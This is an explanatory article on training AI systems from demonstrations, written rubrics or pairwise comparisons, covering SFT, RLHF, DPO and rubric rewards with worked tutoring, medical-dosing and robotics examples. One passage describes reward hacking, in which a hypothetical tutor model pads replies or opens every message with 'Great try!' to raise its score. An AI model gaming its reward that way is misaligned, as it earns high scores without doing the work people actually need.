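# Learning from Demonstrations versus Written Rubrics in Training AI Systems

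## Three ways to tell a learning system what good work is

Demonstrations and written rubrics are two ways to train an AI system to do a task. A demonstration is a record of someone doing the task well, such as an expert's answer to a question or the movements of a robot arm that a person steers. A rubric is a list of written criteria, usually weighted, that a judge uses to score an attempt. Many developers also use comparisons, or preference data, in which a person marks the better of two attempts without having to give a reason. Comparisons and rubrics both rely on judging work rather than producing it, but the judge's task is different in each.

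The choice matters more now that developers improve models mainly through written principles, rubrics and automatic checks (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026, *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*). These methods have no obvious way to capture what people value in a piece of work but cannot put into words.

### One reply, specified three ways

A tutor asks a pupil for the value of 6 times 9 + 2, and the pupil answers 99. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) uses this exchange, taken from a collection of real tutoring conversations, in an experiment on expert knowledge. The right answer is 56. Adding before multiplying, a common mistake, would give 66, so it doesn't explain the pupil's answer. The pupil may have multiplied 9 by 11 or guessed. The tutor now has to write one message back, which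 is harder than doing the arithmetic. Suppose a developer wants a language model to write that message.

One option is to have an experienced teacher write the reply and train the model to copy it. In *Bridging the Novice-Expert Gap via Models of Decision-Making*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) gathered expert replies for 700 excerpts from text-based sessions with children in first to fifth grade. When one child answered 11 for 15 − 6, the expert wrote that this was almost right, then counted down six numbers from 15 to 9. For the pupil who said 99, a teacher might write: "Good try! Let's do the multiplying first. If six bags hold nine sweets each, how many sweets is that?"

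A comparison starts from replies that already exist. Cho and colleagues print two that GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, wrote in response to the pupil's answer of 99. One invites the pupil to take another look, and asks for 6 times 9 and then for the result of adding 2. The other works through both steps and gives the correct answer, 56. A teacher who ticks the questioning reply has produced a comparison, and the developer receives only the tick. Wang and colleagues collected similar judgements. Teachers who did not know the source of either reply marked on a five-point scale which one they would rather use as the tutor.

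For a rubric, somebody has to write the standard down. The one in Cho and colleagues has three criteria. A useful reply leads pupils to notice and correct their own mistake, and helps them with similar questions later. A caring reply expresses kindness or concern. A human-sounding reply does not read as if a machine had typed it. GPT-4o gave each reply a mark from 0 to 10 on each criterion, and the researchers took the average, which amounts to a weight of one third apiece. In general the score is

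w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃,

where each s is a mark and each w the weight of that criterion. Take some invented marks. The questioning reply gets 8 for usefulness, 6 for caring and 7 for sounding human, and the reply that announces 56 gets 2, 7 and 6. Under equal weights the questioning reply wins by 7 to 5. Put eight tenths of the weight on caring and one tenth on each of the others, and it loses by 6.3 to 6.4. The weights are therefore part of the standard, and whoever writes the criteria has to choose them too.

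### How training uses each signal

Researchers call the system being trained a policy, meaning a rule that turns a situation into an action. Here the situation is the conversation so far and the action is the tutor's reply. A language model builds its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a program draws one of them.

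Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the standard way to train a language model on demonstrations. The developer starts with a model that has already learned general patterns of language from a large body of text, and gives it the conversation that ends in 99 together with the expert's reply. The training program computes the probability that the model assigns to each word of that reply, and then adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, so that those probabilities rise. If x is the conversation, y₁, y₂ and so on are the expert's words, and π is the policy, training raises

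log π(y₁ | x) + log π(y₂ | x, y₁) + …

With enough examples, the model learns to write roughly what the teachers would have written, often even to pupils whose mistakes are not in the data. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the language-model form of behaviour cloning, in which a policy learns to predict the demonstrator's action in each situation. Every word has equal weight in the training loss. The model is trained to reproduce the encouragement, the decision to begin with the multiplication and even a stray comma, because a demonstration doesn't indicate which of its features made it good.

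Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model on its own attempts. The model writes several replies to the pupil's 99, each reply receives a number called the reward, and the training program makes high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. In one common version, the program compares each reply's reward with the average for its batch. Four replies with rewards of 8, 7, 5 and 4 have an average of 6, so their differences from it are +2, +1, −1 and −2, which set the direction and size of each adjustment. Nobody has to supply a perfect reply. But if all four replies give away the answer and score 4, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from that pupil.

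The reward can come from a program that checks the work, for example by running tests on code. This method is called RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The reward can also come from a language model that scores the work, with or without a rubric in its instructions. Training on such scores is a form of RL from AI feedback (RLAIF). GPT-4o graded replies this way in the tutoring experiment, but its grades were not used for training. To get a reward from comparisons, the developer first trains a second model, the reward model, on many pairs of replies until it tends to give the preferred reply in each pair the higher score. The developer then uses the reward model to score replies that no person has read. This is the usual form of RL from human feedback (RLHF).

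### Doing, recognising and stating

Each signal requires a different ability from the person who provides it. A teacher who writes a demonstration has to answer the pupil well. A teacher who compares two replies only has to recognise the better one. Someone who writes a rubric has to state what makes a reply good, in words that a judge without their experience can apply correctly.

Judging good work, producing it and explaining it are separate abilities, though good teachers often have some of each. Plenty of people can tell which of two jokes is funnier without being able to write either or explain the difference. A teacher may handle a hundred wrong answers well but be unable to say much about how. A lecturer in education may state sound principles for correcting mistakes, then not know what to do when a nine-year-old makes one.

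Raters comparing replies only need to recognize the better one, because their reasons are never recorded. If the questioning reply won because it left the pupil something to do, the system can learn that only from patterns across many pairs. The line between comparisons and rubrics can blur. Wang and colleagues also asked their raters which reply was more useful and which more caring, so the raters had written criteria but still judged for themselves which reply met them better.

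A rubric conveys only what its author states. Cho and colleagues adapted their definition of usefulness from the earlier study, noticed that it did not explicitly penalise replies that give pupils the answer, and added a sentence that did. A judge who applied the old wording literally had little reason to prefer the reply that asks questions to the one that announces 56, although many teachers would have preferred it at a glance.

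Describing how one works is also different from describing what makes the result good. The teachers who worked with Wang and colleagues described their procedure as three decisions: infer what kind of error the pupil has made, choose a strategy such as giving a hint or simplifying the question, and decide what the strategy is meant to achieve. Those steps can guide a person or a model in writing a reply, but they don't specify how many marks the finished reply deserves.

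### Verifiable, articulable and tacit

How far a rubric can go depends on the standard it has to express. A feature of good work is verifiable if a program can check it, and articulable if someone can express it in words that a judge can apply. Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people show in performance or judgement but cannot fully put into words. Spangher and colleagues arrange these in a formula for the preference that people show for a text X:

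P(X) = V(X) + A(X) + T(X) + ε(X).

V is the part that programs can measure, A is the further part that written criteria can convey, T is the part that people share but neither programs nor criteria capture, and ε is a mixture of noise and individual taste. Their example is whether other researchers will often cite an academic paper. Reproducible experiments belong under V, comparison with appropriate baselines (the existing methods that a new one should beat) under A, and elegant presentation under T.

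In the tutoring case, a program can check with perfect reliability whether the figure 56 appears in the reply, but this measures little of the reply's quality. Whether the reply leads the pupil to find the mistake can be put into words as a criterion, which a person or a language model can then apply. Both methods might miss the right tone. This pupil had written "yay" a moment before getting the sum badly wrong, and an experienced teacher may sense how brisk or gentle the next message should be.

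Spangher and colleagues estimate T by subtraction. They measure how much better a model predicts people's preferences when it trains on those preferences directly than when it has only written and programmed criteria, and they call the difference the articulability gap. They do not claim that the gap is tacit knowledge. Their tests rule out competing explanations but do not show what the gap consists of.

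The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, who started from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". His example was that people can pick out a familiar face among thousands but usually cannot say how they do it. Comparisons depend on this ability to recognize something without being able to state how.

Gilbert Ryle had earlier distinguished knowing how to do something from knowing that something is so. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), he wrote that "truths can be imparted, procedures can only be inculcated" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How*). Intellectualists reply that knowing how is a kind of knowing that. Many of them add that the knower must grasp the fact in a practical way, since someone who watches a swimmer and correctly believes "that is a way I could swim" may still not know how to swim. Ryle's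 point is a weaker objection to rubrics than it first appears, because in RL the judge uses the rubric and the policy learns the procedure by practice, so the rubric has to describe success but need not explain how to achieve it.

In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, the sociologist Harry Collins distinguishes bodily ("somatic") tacit knowledge from collective tacit knowledge, which belongs to a society. Chicago Reference's summary of his book on the subject gives the example of cycling, where keeping one's balance takes bodily knowledge and riding in traffic also takes collective knowledge. Collins thinks people could in principle make bodily knowledge explicit, but he sees no foreseeable way to do the same for collective knowledge. He also describes a shallower, "relational" kind, which stays unspoken because someone is keeping a secret or because nobody thought to mention it. The missing sentence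 about giving pupils the answer looks like relational knowledge, and one revision fixed the omission. Judging what a child will find kind or condescending probably takes collective knowledge, and a longer rubric may not help much there.

### Where the advocates disagree

Much of the disagreement is about whether experts can state the standards they apply. Advocates of rubrics need only believe that questioning and revision will bring out most of what matters, even if a teacher can't list everything at first. Advocates of demonstrations expect the list to leave out part of what experts do, however long the revision goes on. The two approaches conflict in a small way in the tutoring data. The expert who counted down from 15 to 9 gave the child the answer, and a judge who followed the amended definition of usefulness would probably take marks off for it. The expert may have made a mistake, or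 the criterion may fail to allow for a child who needs to see the counting done once. In the second case, training on the rubric would remove something that the expert was right to do.

The case for comparisons depends on how much of human preference written criteria miss, and what the missing part is. If it is mostly fatigue, mood and a liking for long answers, a rubric improves on the raters by leaving it out. But if written criteria miss taste that a whole community of teachers shares, a model trained only on those criteria will lack that taste, and its rubric scores won't show the gap.

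Advocates also disagree about whether a learner can find good behaviour without being shown any. RL can strengthen behaviour that the learner already produces some of the time, such as a language model asking a helpful question in one reply out of ten. If a robot arm never grasps the cup by accident, RL has nothing to strengthen, and the argument for demonstrations is stronger. How many tasks resemble each case is an empirical question.

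The advocates' remaining dispute is about which failures arise soonest when training optimizes heavily for one signal, and which of them a developer would notice in time. A policy that copies experts also copies their habits and errors, and may have no good example to follow in situations they never faced. A policy that pursues a reward can fall into reward hacking, which means raising the score without doing better at what the score should measure. For example, a tutor model might learn to open every message with "Great try!" because the caring criterion rewards it, or to write at length because raters tended to prefer longer replies.

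## The case for written criteria

Advocates of rubrics want experts to state what a good answer must contain rather than write model answers or choose between finished ones. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts from the weaknesses of other RL rewards. Reward models trained on comparisons need many of them and tend to pick up superficial features such as length and formatting. Automatic checks avoid this, but they work only where a program can recognise the right answer, which rules out much of medicine. Rubrics would bring some of the clarity of an automatic check to questions with no single right answer. Scale AI, the company behind the paper, describes the expert's new role as "architect of the evaluation criteria".

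### What a list of criteria offers

Anyone can read a rubric and correct it. One chemistry question in the *Rubrics as Rewards* dataset mentions "immulcifiers", apparently a garbling of "emulsifiers". The language model that wrote the rubric copied the word, so one of the rubric's seven criteria requires an explanation of how immulcifiers affect solubility. A chemist could quickly delete that criterion. A reward model trained on comparisons may make equally silly mistakes, but it has no written criteria for a person to edit.

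Separate criteria also help a developer see where the judge goes wrong. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, had a language model judge 100 synthetic chatbot conversations on six criteria. On the criterion for length, the model caught 70% of the cases of brevity but only 14% of those of verbosity, a weakness that a single overall score would have hidden.

Partial credit matters because a group of attempts that all get the same reward teaches the model nothing. If the reward is all or nothing and each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of this in a group of G attempts is

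p^G + (1 − p)^G.

*Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question that the model gets right one time in ten. If the model makes eight attempts per group, all eight fail in 43% of groups, and it learns nothing from those groups. A rubric can still rank the eight failures by how close each came to a correct answer.

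Bansal and colleagues at the investment company Vanguard trained a model to rewrite questions so that a search system would find the passages that answer them. With a hit-or-miss reward, only 6.5% of groups of rewrites contained any differences in reward to learn from. A graded measure of the search results raised this to 41.4%, and adding a rubric raised it to about 44%. But with the graded measure alone, the system found an answer in its top three results for 71.9% of questions, the same as with no rewriting. Adding the rubric raised this to 74.0%. The improvement is small and comes from a general question-answering dataset rather than from finance, their intended field. Still, it suggests that a finer-grained reward helps only if it measures something worth improving.

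A rubric also lets a small amount of expert time guide a large training run. Vanguard's experts graded about 100 rewrites and explained their grades, and the researchers condensed the explanations into four weighted criteria. A language model then applied those criteria to more than 600,000 rewrites during training, eight for each of 79,000 questions.

Finally, a rubric doesn't tie the learner to one example answer. Supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's reply about bags of sweets would favour that wording, but a reply about football stickers, or one with no story, can equally satisfy the criterion "asks the pupil to work out 6 times 9 first".

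### From a question to a reward

Gunjal and colleagues began with about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions, each with a reference answer that stood in for expert guidance. They gave a language model each question and its reference answer, and told it to write 7 to 20 criteria depending on the question's complexity. It wrote 7.5 on average. The model labelled each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall, meaning a common mistake. Each criterion had to make sense on its own, so that a judge without medical knowledge could apply it.

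One question is how much sodium bicarbonate a 50-year-old man with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. A standard formula multiplies his base deficit (a measure of how much base his blood lacks) by his weight in kilograms and by 0.3, which gives 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 milliequivalents (mEq). The reference answer is to give only about 150 mEq at first, because correcting the acidity too fast is risky.

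The table paraphrases the seven criteria for this question and adds invented verdicts on three possible answers. The careful answer works out the full requirement, recommends 150 mEq and explains why, but leaves out the patient's blood readings. The full-dose answer discusses the readings and recommends all 780 mEq. The bare answer is only "about 150 mEq over four hours".

| Criterion | Label and weight | Careful | Full dose | Bare |
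|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula | Essential, 1.0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | Essential, 1.0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Explains why the first correction is only partial | Important, 0.7 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Shows the calculation, then the safer dose | Important, 0.7 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood readings | Important, 0.7 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Notes that the base deficit indicates severe acidosis | Optional, 0.3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
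| Mentions the risk of correcting too fast | Pitfall, 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The weights are the paper's own, though its first version used 0.8 for pitfalls. For scoring, the researchers phrase pitfalls positively, so an answer earns credit by avoiding the mistake. The reward is a weighted sum, as in the tutoring example, but normalised by the total weight:

r = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ),

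where each c is 1 if the judge considers the criterion satisfied and 0 otherwise. The division keeps the reward between 0 and 1 however many criteria a question has. The weights here add up to 5.3. The careful answer scores 4.3/5.3 = 0.81, the full-dose answer 2.0/5.3 = 0.38 and the bare answer 1.0/5.3 = 0.19.

During training the policy, a model with about 7 billion parameters, writes 16 answers to each question and a second language model judges them. The comparison with the group's average then works as before, except that this method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), also divides by the standard deviation to get each answer's advantage:

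A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation.

If the three answers above were the whole group, the mean would be 0.46 and the standard deviation 0.26, so the advantages would be +1.35, −0.31 and −1.04. The update therefore penalizes the bare answer more than three times as heavily as the full-dose one, although the bare answer gives the recommended dose and the full dose could harm the patient. The instructions for writing these rubrics call an answer invalid if it misses an essential criterion, but a weighted sum lets credit for other criteria offset the miss.

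A gate can prevent this. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses one that gives an answer no reward if it earns less than half credit on any essential criterion, or only partial credit on two or more. The full-dose answer would then score zero. The bare answer would too, because it omits the formula, so the scores depend heavily on which criteria are labeled essential.

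Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole list of criteria and asking for one overall score from 1 to 10, which they rescaled to between 0 and 1. The judge can then treat a dangerous dose as disqualifying without a special rule. In the paper's first version, this worked better than a weighted sum of separate verdicts. On HealthBench-1k, a set of 1,000 examples from a medical benchmark, the trained model scored 0.319 with the overall score and 0.298 with the weighted sum, when both methods used rubrics from the same model.

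Scale AI's headline claim is a 28% relative improvement over a model that scored 0.249 and was trained using a judge with neither a rubric nor a reference answer. But a model trained using a judge that compared each attempt with the reference answer scored 0.316. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from the knowledge in the reference answer, whether or not anyone turns it into a rubric. HealthBench also grades answers against physician-written criteria, which may favour a model trained on criteria.

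The overall score loses some of the transparency that makes rubrics attractive, because a developer who sees a 4 can't tell which criterion lowered the score. Rao and Callison-Burch prefer to have the judge assess each criterion separately, since its rating of one quality can otherwise affect its ratings of the rest. Gunjal and colleagues' results favour the overall score as a training reward, but separate verdicts are more useful for finding out why training went wrong.

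RL with verifiable rewards can be seen as the simplest case of the same formula. The rubric has a single criterion, "the final answer matches the correct one", with a weight of 1, so the reward is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

### Earlier forms

Rubrics come from educational measurement, where they make marking standards explicit. In *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) count constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, among the first attempts to do the same for language models. It replaced human labels with feedback from a model that followed written principles. In their account, rubrics served mainly to evaluate models until 2023. Then RL with automatic checks succeeded in mathematics and coding, which drew attention to the lack of a comparable reward for open-ended tasks. Rule-based rewards, from 2024, belong to the type that Chen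 and colleagues call atomic, in which each criterion, like the bicarbonate criteria, is a minimal yes-or-no statement about the answer.

### Who writes the criteria

The most expensive rubrics come from human experts. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) describes how experts write them for Surge AI, where all four researchers work. An expert first reads several model answers and restates what the user wants and why. For example, if someone summarises an economics article in fluent Spanish and asks for help improving their Spanish, a criterion based on a literal reading of the request might reward a list of beginner's vocabulary.

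The expert then tests each criterion on the judge. They mark a reference answer by hand, check that the judge agrees, edit the answer so that the correct verdict flips, and check that the judge's verdict flips too. One criterion for a poem was "avoid alliteration", and the judge marked the words "his heart" as a violation. The criterion's author rewrote it to specify repeated consonants at the start of stressed syllables, and the judge then marked both versions of the poem correctly.

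Surge's experts wrote 1,000 training prompts in this way, mostly about professional writing and planning, with 10 to 40 criteria each. Mehta and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion parameters on about 900 of them and kept the rest for testing. The share of criteria that the model satisfied on the test prompts rose from 57.9% to 73.4%, about level with a model roughly 60 times its size that hadn't had this training. Scores also rose on two benchmarks from other organisations, by 8.4 points on AdvancedIF and 10.1 on MultiChallenge. These gains are better evidence, because the model can't have achieved them merely by learning the quirks of Surge's rubrics. The biggest gain, 22.1 points, was in keeping to instructions over several turns of conversation, although every training prompt had only one turn.

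These figures come from a single training run, and Mehta and colleagues advise trusting their rough size rather than the exact values. They did not train a second model on the same prompts with criteria written by a language model, so the experiment doesn't show how much the experts added. Surge AI and Scale AI both sell expert-written training data to AI developers, so they benefit if developers conclude that they need it.

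A smaller experiment by Rao and Callison-Burch gives reason for caution about such gains. They trained a model on about 320 prompts from AdvancedIF, with expert-written criteria, and its average score on 81 other prompts rose from 0.756 to 0.795. But they had also used those 81 prompts to choose the best point in the training run, which inflates the result. When a different judge marked newly generated answers, the gain shrank to 0.023, small enough to be due to chance.

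Having a language model write the criteria is far cheaper, but it writes better ones when it can see reference answers. When Gunjal and colleagues used OpenAI's o3-mini to write rubrics, the model trained with them scored 35.9% on HealthBench-1k if o3-mini had seen reference answers and 32.4% if it had not. Some reference answers contain little information. For the question about immulcifiers, the reference answer is one sentence stating that boric acid dissolves better in ethanol than in benzene, so the language model had to draw most of the other criteria from the question and its own knowledge.

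Criteria can also come from contrasting better answers with worse ones. Vanguard's experts did this when they explained why one rewrite worked better than another, and a language model can do it with the policy's own attempts. In *ARBOR* (2026), a model compares several attempts by a search agent, a system that looks up information in steps, and derives criteria for how to search. The system stores these criteria for later questions. A rubric written only from a reference answer may include points that every attempt satisfies, or that none does, and neither kind helps to rank them. Comparing attempts draws attention to the points where they differ.

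Some developers keep revising the criteria while the policy trains. In experiments on simulated online shopping, *Using Experience Twice* (2026) found that rubrics the model wrote before training worked better than rewarding only the outcome, and that writing new ones during training raised the success rate by another 4.8 percentage points. *MetaRubric* (2026) revised 45.2% of its 10,448 criteria for health questions at least once. Freezing both the wording and the weights lowered the score on a difficult health benchmark by 3.17 points. Revision can improve on the first draft, but a person who wants to inspect the criteria then has to reread them as they change.

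### Dividing the work between programs and judges

A rubric can mix criteria that a program can check with criteria that need judgement. Yu and colleagues at Huawei do this for questions about images. If a criterion concerns a definite value, such as the time on a clock, a language model extracts the value from the answer and a program compares it with the correct one. For other criteria, such as whether the answer conveys the same meaning as a reference text, a language model gives a score of 0, 0.5 or 1.

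They also restrict what each model can see. They withhold the correct value from the extractor, which might otherwise copy it instead of reading the answer. They withhold the image from both the extractor and the judge, because the judge might work out the time from the picture and give credit to an answer that never mentions it. The researchers also rule out disguised judgements, in which, for example, a model decides whether a man in a red hat is standing to the left of a bicycle and the program only checks that the model answered yes.

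Training with these rubrics produced higher average scores across 15 benchmarks than training on automatic answer checks alone. The gains were modest, at 1.3, 1.7 and 0.8 points, but they appeared on all three sets of training data.

### Generic and prompt-specific criteria

Critics object that criteria such as accuracy and clarity are too vague to teach a model much. The tutoring experiment used a rubric of this kind, with the same three criteria for every pupil. Early results from Gunjal and colleagues support the objection. They tried four generic criteria: that an answer be correct, complete, concise and helpful. A model trained on these scored 0.247 on HealthBench-1k, no better than the 0.249 it scored when the judge had no criteria.

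To fix this, Gunjal and colleagues write a new list for each prompt. In a separate test, the score was 0.372 with prompt-specific rubrics and 0.290 with generic ones. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 0.356. The score was slightly higher without the weights (0.376) or without the pitfalls (0.384). Gunjal and colleagues suspect that language models are poor at predicting which mistakes a learner will make, since this often takes human experience. Criteria that fit the question seem to matter more than the right weights, at least when the judge gives one overall score, as it did in this test.

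*ARES* (2026) also found that question-specific rubrics did better on average, but generic ones did better on HealthBench and WritingBench. Gunjal and colleagues found the opposite on a subset of HealthBench, so the advantage of specific criteria must depend partly on the rest of the training set-up. *ARES* suggests that generic rubrics may be enough where a benchmark rewards broad qualities. They are less likely to be enough for a request that sets a word limit, a format and a list of required keywords, because a broad criterion such as "clarity" covers none of these.

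A developer can also combine specific and generic criteria. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), an LLM judge compared research plans from models trained on different rubrics. It preferred the model trained on both kinds of criteria in 63.4% of comparisons with a model trained on generic criteria alone, and in 69.1% of comparisons with one trained on specific criteria alone. The exception was feasibility, on which the combined model won only 16.2% and 28.6% of the comparisons, respectively, perhaps because a plan that tries to satisfy both lists takes on too much to carry out.

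## The case for comparisons without stated reasons

Advocates of comparisons think that writing a rubric requires people to start with the hardest step, defining good work. People can often recognise good work that they can neither do nor define, so these advocates think training should start from what people choose.

Someone who watches a robot attempt a task twice can usually tell which attempt went better, even when success is hard to specify or demonstrate. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that scrambles eggs. A programmer would have to express success as a function of the robot's sensor readings, and it isn't clear how. Demonstrating the task may be no easier if the robot has many joints and a body unlike a person's. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022) adds that people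 rarely give robots near-optimal demonstrations, partly because remote control is difficult.

The difficulty with text is that a language model can already imitate many kinds of writing, good and bad. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that a model should recognize a misconception that half the population holds, but shouldn't assert it half the time. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) observe in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* that supervised fine-tuning also treats an invented fact much like a harmless synonym. Comparisons indicate which of the model's possible outputs people prefer.

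Christiano and colleagues found that people were more consistent when comparing attempts than when giving them numerical scores. In simulated robot tasks, learning from comparisons also worked much better than learning from scores, even when a program supplied both without error. In Atari games, neither was reliably better.

### Turning choices into scores

RL needs a number for each attempt, and a tick isn't one. The usual bridge is a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every attempt has a hidden score r, and that the chance of a rater preferring attempt 1 to attempt 2 is

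P(1 over 2) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = σ(r₁ − r₂),

where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)). Suppose the questioning reply to the pupil who said 99 has a score of 1.5, and the reply that announces 56 has a score of 0.5. Then the chance that a teacher prefers the questioning reply is 4.48 / (4.48 + 1.65) = 0.73. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would give the same answer, because only the difference counts. Elo ratings in chess work in a similar way, with the gap between two players' points giving the chance that one beats the other.

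Nobody knows the hidden scores, so the developer trains a reward model to estimate them. Stiennon and colleagues start with a fine-tuned language model and add a layer that outputs a single number. For each pair, with w the reply that the rater preferred and l the other, training reduces

loss = −log σ(r_w − r_l).

If the teacher ticked the questioning reply, the loss is −log 0.73 = 0.31, and the training program moves the two scores slightly further apart. If the teacher ticked the other reply, the loss is 1.31, and the program pushes them together almost three times as hard.

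Disagreement among raters lets the reward model learn how far apart two replies should score. If 73 teachers in 100 choose the questioning reply, the loss is lowest when its score is about 1 higher than the other reply's. If 90 choose it, the best difference is about 2.2. But each reply gets only one score, so when half the teachers strongly prefer one reply and half strongly prefer the other, the two get equal scores, as they would if no teacher had a preference.

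Raters also make careless mistakes. In the basic formula, the predicted chance that a rater picks the higher-scoring option approaches 100% as the gap between scores grows, so one wrong choice on an easy pair can badly distort the scores. Christiano and colleagues therefore assume that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, which caps the predicted chance at 95%.

### Training the policy, with or without a reward model

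During RL, developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward model's score when the policy moves away from the model that they started with:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)].

Here π_ref is the starting model and β sets the strength of the penalty. Stiennon and colleagues used β = 0.05 in their main runs. If training has made a summary 20 times as likely as it was at the start, the penalty is 0.05 × log 20 = 0.15. The penalty discourages the policy from settling on one kind of answer. It also keeps the policy's outputs close to the kinds of text the reward model was trained on, because optimising too hard against a learned score eventually makes the outputs worse.

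Rafailov and colleagues found a way to skip both the separate reward model and the RL. Their method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), starts from a known result about which policy earns the highest penalised reward:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x).

This policy takes the starting model's probability for each reply and multiplies it by a factor that grows with the reply's score. Z(x) rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Computing Z(x) would require a sum over every possible reply, which is impractical, but the equation can be solved for the score:

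r(x, y) = β log[π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x).

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so the Z terms cancel. What remains is a loss made entirely of probabilities that the two language models can supply:

loss = −log σ(β log[π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log[π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)]).

Suppose β is 0.1, and training has doubled the probability of the preferred reply and halved that of the other. The bracket comes to 0.1 × (0.69 + 0.69) = 0.14, which corresponds to a 53% chance of choosing the preferred reply. If teachers nearly always choose it, training still has to raise that figure a lot. The loss gives the most weight to pairs that the policy still ranks in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting the model's output could degenerate.

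In the original paper's tests, on models with up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or beat RL at summarising and single-turn dialogue. It is also simpler and takes less compute, since the policy doesn't have to generate text during training. But basic DPO trains only on a fixed set of pairs, whereas a reward model can score new answers as the policy changes.

### The backflip

Christiano and colleagues used comparisons to teach backflips to Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. A person watched two clips of Hopper, each lasting one to two seconds, and chose the better one, called them equal or declined to compare them. The researchers used these choices to train a reward model while training Hopper to score well on it, so later clips showed a more capable robot. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, Hopper could backflip, land upright and repeat. The researchers made the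 comparisons themselves, and their evidence of success is a video.

They ran a stricter test on tasks that already had a scoring formula, which they hid from the learner. With 700 human comparisons, the learner came close to what RL achieved with the real formula on eight simulated robot tasks. Most of the raters were contractors who had read a one- or two-sentence task description and took three to five seconds per pair. The learner did less well on Atari games. Even with 5,500 comparisons, it never got past the first level of Q*bert, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing.

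In 2017 the researchers could easily describe a backflip in words, but they lacked a way to turn the description into a reward. Comparisons gave them one without requiring anyone to steer Hopper through the movement. The experiment doesn't show that the raters' choices contained anything a written criterion would miss. A written instruction even helped on one task, where contractors who were told to favour a four-legged robot that was "standing upright" trained it better than a program that compared clips by the true score.

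Later work shows that the reward model's input has to cover enough of the attempt. *Preference Transformer* (2023) trained Hopper to do double backflips from 300 comparisons. A reward model that scored each moment separately failed because it couldn't count the rotations.

### The summaries

Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI applied the method to summarization, which has no obvious formula for success. They used Reddit posts whose writers had added short summaries. Raters compared 64,832 pairs of summaries, some written by people and some by models, and the researchers used the results to train a reward model and then a policy.

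Raters preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter policy trained on comparisons to those written by the Reddit posters in 61% of cases. For a model ten times larger, trained only to copy the posters' summaries, the figure was 43%. The policies trained on comparisons tended to write longer summaries, which accounts for part of their advantage. After an adjustment for length, raters still preferred the summaries of a 6.7-billion-parameter policy about 65% of the time. That policy also summarised news articles almost as well as a model of the same size trained on news summaries, although it was trained only on Reddit posts, so it had probably learned something about summarising in general.

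Demonstrations and comparisons weren't tested on equal terms. Reddit users wrote their summaries for their own purposes, while raters trained by the researchers spent thousands of hours on the comparisons. Stiennon and colleagues say they couldn't afford to collect a similar quantity of careful demonstrations. Their result therefore shows that comparisons can make a model better than the examples it started from, but not that comparisons are a better use of the same money than careful demonstrations.

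The raters' instructions listed six criteria, beginning with whether a summary captures the essence of the post and ending with whether it matches the post's style. Criteria near the top generally mattered more. But the instructions gave no "hard and fast rules" for trading one against another, and said raters would learn this through practice and feedback. A rubric that uses a weighted sum needs its weights set in advance. The researchers could name the criteria, but they taught raters how to balance them partly by correcting their choices.

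### What a tick leaves out

A choice between two attempts carries at most one bit of information, and less when the outcome is predictable. If the reward model already gives one attempt a 95% chance of being chosen, the expected information is about 0.29 bits. All 64,832 choices in the summarisation study would fit into roughly 8 kilobytes. A demonstration, by contrast, records what the expert did at every step.

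Developers can get more information from each question by choosing it well. Bıyık proposes selecting the comparisons likely to teach the robot the most, or asking people to rank several attempts at once. But when Christiano and colleagues asked about pairs on which several reward models' predictions differed, this worked worse on some tasks than picking pairs at random.

A tick also doesn't record the reason for the choice. In one difficult case from Stiennon and colleagues, a woman planning her wedding dreads shopping for a dress without her mother. One summary claims that she has doubts about trying on dresses, which she never quite says. The other is accurate, but includes only her fear of crying and offending her future mother-in-law. Four raters chose the first summary and three chose the second. The first group may have cared more about coverage and the second about accuracy, but this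 can't be determined from the ticks. The reward model may then learn to favor a feature that merely coincided with the real reason.

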